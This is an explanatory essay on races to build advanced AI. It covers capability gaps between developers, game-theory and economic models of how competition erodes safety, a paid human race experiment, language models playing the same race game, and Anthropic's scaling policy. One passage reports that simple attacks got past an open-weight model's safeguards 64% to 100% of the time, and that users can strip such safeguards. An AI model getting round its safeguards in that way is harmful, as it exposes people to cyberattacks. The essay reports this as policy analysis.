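# Races to build advanced AI, and how one developer's caution can be undone by another

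## The two AI races and the three ways caution is undone

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence in which each competitor fears the consequences of coming second. Two such races are under way. A few companies, most of the leading ones American, compete for customers, researchers and investment, while the United States and China compete for economic and military advantage. Care takes time in both races, so a company that tests a model for three more months before releasing it, or a country that makes its companies do so, may fall behind a less careful rival.

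The competitors are developers, both companies (often called labs) and state projects. They compete to build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. Training and running a model both take compute (computing power), which in practice comes from data centers full of specialized chips. Most leading companies keep their models closed, which means they keep the weights private and sell access. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

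Whether a model is closed or open matters because it affects the safeguards that keep the model from causing harm. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a habit of refusing to help with cyberattacks. Others are placed around the model, such as a filter that screens requests or a rule about who gets access. A company can put a filter around a model it runs itself, but not around a copy on a stranger's computer. The stakes rise as models become more capable, and would be highest with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

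### Companies and countries

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that both races are barely controlled and that their only real constraints are money and physical supplies such as chips and electricity. He estimates that around five companies are in the commercial race, with a range from "perhaps just two" to a dozen.

Rivalry between the countries loosens the rules on the companies, and Ferguson gives examples from Washington. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year while arguing that AI rules would help China gain superiority. In May 2026 President Trump put off an executive order on voluntary government review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get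 in the way. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

Companies also influence the race between countries. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. One country can therefore see a commercial release in the other as a gain in military potential, whatever the developer intended. Ferguson concludes that an arms-control deal between the superpowers would also relieve the pressure on American companies. That seems at most half right, since the companies would still fear each other.

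"Arms race" is a loose name for the competition to build advanced AI. Strictly, an arms race is a military build-up by rival states, each arming against the other. AI has military uses, but it is also a commercial technology that companies would keep developing even if the two governments stopped being rivals. People even disagree about whether the two countries are racing toward the same goal.

### Who is in front, and by how much

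The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and two days later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter that it had scored 174. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* equates a gap of eight points with about four months in the first part of 2026. On that rough conversion, these three American companies were within a few months of one another.

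The best Chinese models come next, and the leading ones are open-weight. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

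A gap measured this way is shortest on the day of a release and grows by a day every day after that, so estimates differ partly because people made them at different times. They also depend on the index used. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared in October, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis measure, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Three months is a fair middle figure, and it is close to Epoch AI's earlier averages of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

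The gap between open-weight and closed models looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Kimi's weights came out after Barry's estimate, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Kimi on three simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, which implies a gap of roughly five months.

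Chinese developers stay this close with far less hardware. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain how Chinese developers keep up.

All these figures compare public models, but a developer's best model is often not public. Its staff can use a new model for weeks or months while the company tests it or decides whether to release it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by the independent evaluator METR to calculate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five index points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. If those points are about the same size as Epoch's, the gap adds another two or three months of lead.

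The head start has practical value. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before its general release. His team moved some of its plans forward by six months. Safety worries can also lengthen the head start. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. A model withheld for that reason can still help build its successor.

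### Two games with different remedies

With leads this short, each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. Two simple models from game theory describe this situation. In both, developers A and B each choose whether to be careful or to cut safety, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

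In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting safety always pays:

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. Cutting corners gives A one more point whatever B does, so A does it. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful. A penalty of more than one point for cutting corners, whether a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers, would make care the better choice whatever the other does. Better information about B would not give A a reason to be careful, and neither would a promise from B, since each does best by breaking its promise.

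The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Here caution pays if the other is cautious too:

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts safety** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Winning by cutting corners is now worth less than shared caution, perhaps because the winner would also suffer from whatever its unsafe system did. If A is sure that B will be careful, A gets 4 by being careful and only 3 by cutting corners. If A is sure that B will cut corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. The outcome is therefore stable when both are careful and when both cut corners, and A's choice depends on how confident it is in B. If B is careful with probability *p*, A gets an average of 4*p* by being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 −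 *p*), or 2 + *p*, by cutting corners. A does better by being careful only when *p* is above two-thirds.

In this game, A needs assurance, meaning evidence that B is being careful. Assurance is harder to get when there are more rivals. Suppose A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to be careful, and one careless rival is enough to spoil the result. The chance that all four are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just short of what A needs. A therefore cuts corners, even though everyone in this example is probably well-meaning.

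It is hard to tell from behavior alone which game fits the AI races. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Both games predict that pressure, because in each a developer refuses to be careful alone, even though it would rather everyone were careful than no one. The games differ only in what a developer would do if it were certain its rivals would be careful, and no developer has been in that position.

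A government that does not know which game its companies are playing has some reason to start by changing the payoffs, because penalties help in both games and assurance helps in only one. In the stag hunt, a penalty of one point lowers the confidence that A needs from two-thirds to one-third. Penalties are less useful between the United States and China, because no authority above them can collect a fine.

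### Overtaking, copying and pressure

A careful developer can be overtaken, which is the 0 in both tables. Given the gaps between models in December 2026, if the maker of the best closed model stopped improving it for three months while everyone else kept their pace, it would be about level with a model that anyone could download. The developer would lose revenue, and its safety practices would apply to a model that was no longer at the frontier.

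Rivals can also copy a cautious developer's work without its safeguards. They may steal the weights, imitate the model through distillation, or rebuild the same abilities from published ideas. The tables leave this out. They treat care as something each developer chooses for its own system, but a rival that copies a carefully built system can remove its safeguards. An agreement among the leading developers would not prevent this unless they also protected their work from copying.

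Events in 2026 show what the result can look like, though they don't show that any copying took place. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind and no meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its protections between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

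Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but independent evidence supports their main point about capability. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. No one can undo such a release. As AISI notes, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its maker cannot recall it. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders five months to repair software before attackers had a comparable tool, but it did not keep the capability from careless people for longer than that.

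Pressure keeps the careful developer in the race but leads it to give up some of its caution. Suppose it expects a rival to release a risky model next month. Delaying its own model would not remove the danger from the rival's, yet the careful developer would bear all the disadvantages of the delay. It therefore shortens its tests, and the rival, noticing this, has a reason to do the same. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners in this way.

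Release dates are weak and ambiguous evidence of this. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. The essay says later models came out fairly soon after training and testing, and attributes the change largely to competition. Faster release may mean less testing, but it also shortens the time a company alone holds a powerful model, which some critics of the companies want. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no developer should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days.

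## Why rivals give up safety to win

In the two games above, a developer is either careful or not, but real developers choose how careful to be and can cut their precautions a little whenever a rival seems close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates the point at which they stop cutting. Its model can be solved by hand, and later models of AI races change one or another of its assumptions.

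### How much safety a race leaves

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

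A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while teams' capabilities can differ by up to ten. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by giving up a little over a tenth of its safety.

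Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then face the same choice, so they settle on the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that *s*, let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε:

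- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

While the gain is larger, every team keeps cutting. But the gain shrinks as *s* falls, because winning is worth less when the winner's AI will probably fail. The cutting stops when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

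*s* = μ/(*en*).

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 1, it gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0% |

Extra rivals reduce the risk a team adds by cutting corners, because its recklessness only matters if it wins, and one of five teams wins only a fifth of the time. Cutting corners still helps a team win by the same amount, ε/μ, however many teams there are.

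When two teams at full enmity both cut safety from *s* = 1 to *s* = 1/2, each still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Even if one team were certain that the other would take every precaution, it would still do best by cutting its own safety level to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. At full enmity the teams are therefore in something like the prisoner's dilemma, but at half that enmity neither has a reason to cut safety at all.

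### When the teams know who is ahead

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it may have to give up some safety to do so. Call its lead over the runner-up Δ (delta), its safety *s*, and the enmity between teams *e*. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up stops competing when letting the leader win is worth at least *s* − Δ, which happens when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore win with a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

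With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader with the same lead chooses a safety of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. Halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. Analysts measure the gaps between real developers in months, but those figures cannot go straight into this formula, because the lead, Δ, is in units of safety given up, and nobody knows how many months a given precaution takes. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams run more risk on average when they know one another's capabilities than when they know nothing.

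Their advice follows from the formulas. Since fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the danger, they suggest merging projects, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research toward approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time, which amounts to raising μ.

### Steep trade-offs and desperate laggards

The runner-up in that race never gambles, because it can see that it would lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the runner-up a chance of winning. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology in steps, from level 1 to level 3, at which the technology is safe. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both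 states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, and a disaster lowers it by 1.

Both states hold back more when the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, meaning that the powerful version is much riskier than the weaker one, so making the powerful version safer can backfire. In one worked example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and one state starts a level ahead. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, both states wait at first, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker version. Between 17% and 20%, they deploy the powerful version if the laggard catches up. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Cutting the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

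Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It matters less between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway and so gain from any improvement in its safety. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until it is large enough to lower the total risk, or work on making a weaker version safe so that states choose it instead.

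A lead also has a different effect here. A laggard gives up if it has no real chance of winning or could live with the other side's victory. In the paper's example, Britain would be unlikely to take large risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. The dangerous laggard has high enmity toward the leader and a decent chance of winning with what it already has. It deploys early, and the leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If this laggard caught up, the danger would fall, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better.

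A longer lead always makes the leader safer under the Δ/*e* rule, but in this model it can provoke the other side. The results differ because Armstrong et al. assume that the higher score always wins, while Stafford et al. assume that a weaker competitor can get lucky. The second assumption seems closer to AI, where no one can be sure which line of research will work. Under that assumption, it is hard to say in general whether slowing a rival down is good for safety.

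### More companies, and races nobody should want

Both models treat a team's capability as given. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies must invest in it. Each company splits limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

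They also find that a company can expect to gain from building AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Companies still race above that level, even though building AGI then has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

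In an invented example, three equally matched companies are deciding whether to race to build AGI. If any of them builds it, there is a 40% chance of a disaster in which every company loses 10. Otherwise, the winner gains 4. Even a company certain to win the race would have a negative expected value, 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6. But a company that stays out while the other two race still faces the disaster, for an expected value of −4. If joining leaves the risk unchanged, it adds a one-third chance of the prize and raises the company's expected value to −3.2. Every company therefore joins, although all three would be better off at 0 if nobody built AGI. This may be why some executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that stopped everyone would be worth more to them than their own chance of winning.

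Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. Below the critical number, more resources can make AGI safer, because companies spend part of them on safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in an industry with few companies.

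### Dividing the hurry into its causes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the motives. He models three companies from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and reaching the end point earlier improves a company's odds of winning.

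A month's delay gives safety research more time, which usually lowers the total hazard (the monthly chance of catastrophe, added up over the whole period). Gan calculates how much hazard a month must remove before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule that slows all three together, 0.25 percentage points is enough. A company deciding alone demands 8.3 points, which have three sources:

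- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points. Money that arrives later is worth less, and this is the only cost of delay under the common rule.
- Shared hazard accounts for 0.50. A company counts the danger to its own business and ignores the equal danger to its two rivals, so it wants three times the reduction that the common rule would require.
- The contest accounts for 7.5. A company that waits alone gives its rivals better odds of winning the prize.

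If the companies race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

These estimates are much less reliable than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then set the contest's strength high enough that they would choose to do so. The 7.5 points are what the other two causes leave unexplained, so they don't measure how badly companies want to win. The exercise does show that impatience and shared hazard together are too weak to explain a race that fast and dangerous.

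The contest's share of the risk also depends on what else one removes. Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while removing the shared-hazard problem alone lowers it to 33%. Those reductions add up to more than the total avoidable risk because the two motives multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reward to choose speed. Averaging over the two orders of removal, Gan attributes 65% of the avoidable risk to the contest. If the race at full speed carries a 25% risk instead, the contest's share drops to 44%, and shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

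In Gan's model, as in the others, risk rises with the number of competitors. Two companies put 11% of their compute into capability research and run a 53% risk, while four put in 95% and run an 81% risk. Gan also finds a milder form of risk compensation. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

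### Does safety cost speed?

All four models assume that a developer must give up some speed or performance to be safer, so their agreement is not strong evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of racing governments, states this assumption outright and treats safety as a tax on capability, because tests and staged releases slow progress. If the loss is small, the race should do less damage. If each unit of safety takes only *k* points off a team's score in the Armstrong model, the equilibrium becomes *s* = μ/(*ken*). When *k* is a half and μ is 1, two teams at full enmity take every precaution, and five teams choose 2/5 instead of 1/5. Teams can therefore take every precaution even when safety lowers their scores, but the more rivals there are, the smaller that loss must be.

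Part of the tax is lost ability, since training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it worse at other things. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several studies in which safety training weakened models' reasoning. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the tax more broadly, as the usefulness a model loses on harmless requests compared with a version without safety training.

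Better methods can reduce this loss. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces some of the damage to training a model to imitate entire answers that it did not write, which disturbs its general reasoning. Correcting mainly the short, safety-relevant parts of the model's own answers gave a better trade-off. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead added material to the text from which a model first learns, and found only a marginal effect on its general abilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

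Chips are a harder constraint, since a chip running safety experiments cannot train a stronger model at the same time. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that a company can take chips from serving customers instead of from capability research. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance, though customers lose the equivalent of 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period. That would be a serious loss for a company competing for revenue and investment, so it would still face a trade-off between safety and money.

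Time is even harder to save, because no training method shortens the months developers need to watch how a new model behaves in limited use before they release it widely.

Safety work can make products better, so some argue that a careful developer should win. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped to develop, also made chatbots follow instructions well enough to sell. A business will not give an AI agent control of its accounts if the agent might empty them. But customers do not always want more safety, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that companies' commercial strategies can raise or lower the demand for it.

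Customers have less power to discipline a careless developer when the prize seems close. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, describe a model in which buyers may find out that a developer ignored safety and refuse its products. That threat affects behavior in a long race, where ordinary sales matter most, but hardly matters in a short race for a huge prize, because the lost sales are small in comparison. If careless work is 1.5 times as fast as careful work, developers in the short race choose it at any disaster risk up to about 78%, although it is better for them as a group only when the risk is below 33%. The 33% threshold counts only the developers' own losses, so it would be lower if it included harm to everyone else.

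Rivals have no competitive reason to give up safety that helps them sell their product or doesn't slow them down. Suppose that in the Armstrong model only safety above 0.4 counted against a team's score. No team would then go below 0.4. With μ = 1 and full enmity, five teams would stay at 0.4 instead of falling to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would drop from 80% to 60%. Two teams would settle at 0.5 either way, because that is already above 0.4. Customers pay for some kinds of safety, such as a model that does what they ask and keeps their data private. They have much less reason to pay for precautions against harm to strangers, or for limits on how a company uses an unreleased model in its own research.

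The size of the prize is also disputed. A critique of the race metaphor in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy a leader's knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant. If so, a rival's success harms a developer less than the race models suppose, which lowers *e*. Quick copying also shortens leads, which lowers Δ, and the leader's safety depends on the ratio of the two. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can lead competing companies to deploy too early, but some may wait and learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own.

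Anthropic has a commercial interest in safety, and its behavior fits the view that such an interest secures a minimum level of safety while competition discourages going further. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic will embed evaluators in the company regardless of what its rivals do, but will do the rest of what the *Pacing the Frontier* statement proposes only if the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also presents AI that improves itself as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, because the company was trying to sound like a normal company.

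## Evidence that competition makes developers less careful

The race models assume that developers work out the odds and act on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in such a race by paying pairs of strangers to run one online. Each person played a company trying to develop a technology before the other.

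### A race between paid players

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe moves them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points in the round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earns 2.4 points and Safe earns 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earns 2 and Safe earns 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. It lasts nine rounds on average, and nobody knows which will be the last. Whoever is in front at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

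Each Unsafe choice raises a player's risk of a setback. A player who always chooses Unsafe faces the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs, and a player who chooses it half the time faces half that risk. Only a player who wins or ties can have a setback, and that player then loses everything earned in the race.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the data did not support them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the 338 people in the main sample chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

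It is surprising that the extra risk made no difference. Suppose each player picks Safe or Unsafe and sticks to it. In a race of average length, a player can expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

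Two Safe players split the prize and earn a point a round, for a total of 59 each. If one switches to Unsafe, that player wins outright but may suffer the setback, and so expects 121.6 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the maximum risk. This is less than 59 only when *r* is above about 0.515. Two Unsafe players each expect 68 × (1 − *r*). If one switches to Safe, that player loses the race and gets 5.4, which is better only when *r* is above about 0.921. Only Unsafe play is therefore stable when *r* is below about 0.515, only Safe play is stable above about 0.921, and both are stable in between.

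At risk levels of 60% and 90%, then, the race is a stag hunt, but the two levels require very different amounts of trust. By the same arithmetic, a player at 60% should choose Safe only if at least 68% sure that the rival will too, while at 90% being 3% sure is enough. People still played Unsafe equally often at both levels. None of the three levels produces a prisoner's dilemma, which in this simplified version requires a risk between about 13% and 51.5%. At 10% there is hardly any conflict, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones.

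These thresholds hold only for players who never change course. A player who opens with one Unsafe move and then copies the rival will beat an always-Safe player by half a step at little risk, so always playing Safe is not stable at any of the three levels. When players can react this way, Unsafe play is stable at 10% and 60%, while at 90% the stable strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival. In the researchers' simulation of players who gradually adopt whatever works, Unsafe play drops from nearly universal to almost nothing once the maximum risk passes about 60%, but real players showed no such drop.

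The researchers added the 10% level because they expected a clearer difference there. Players at that level chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups. But they took part in a later wave, and more than two-thirds of them were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the players at 60%. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

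### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, which makes chance findings more likely. The clearest pattern was copying. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had just done so. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the association was less than half as strong and just short of statistical significance. That doesn't rule out copying, since two strangers may well become reckless together by copying each other.

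The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that this makes players less careful is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, toward more Unsafe play by players who were ahead. If the effect is real, it seems to be mainly that players who have just been careful are less likely to stay careful when they are behind.

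Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show how behavior varies within a race, but not whether people are less careful in a race than they would be alone. The stakes were also small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5 for the whole session.

The biggest difference between the game and AI development is who a disaster harms. In the game, a setback harms only the player who took the risk, and losing the race gives complete protection from it. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best reply to an Unsafe rival is to stay half a step behind and let the rival face the setback. Coming second would not protect a company from a catastrophe caused by a competitor's AI. It is hard to guess how a shared risk would change the results. Players might be more careful if they could hurt others, or less careful if a rival could ruin them whatever they did.

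### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a group that includes both authors of the human experiment, ran the same race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. These are the shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
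| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People also varied more than any one model did. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. Humans produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three and every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A rival's previous move was the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano, whose play depended more on the gap between the two companies. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, which is closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than anything the humans did.

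Describing the company's executive in the instructions as a risk-taker instead of someone very cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. In races of three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. This is a poor test of the race models' prediction that more competitors create more danger, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

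It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17%. The larger models may well do better. The results do show that the same incentives can produce anything from mostly careful to mostly reckless play, depending on the model and how the task is described to it.

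### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Another kind of evidence comes from real developers, several of which publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to build or release. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions, regardless of what anyone else was doing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger.

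Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced it. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research itself:

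- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and wait until it can.

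Under a third clause, if a competitor finds a much better protection at a cost Anthropic could also afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

These clauses closely resemble the formal models. Under them, a company with a lead uses it for safety, as the leader does in Armstrong's model, and a company whose rivals are all careful is careful too, as in the stag hunt. But neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. A single careless developer can create this situation, and it is the one in which a delay would hurt Anthropic most.

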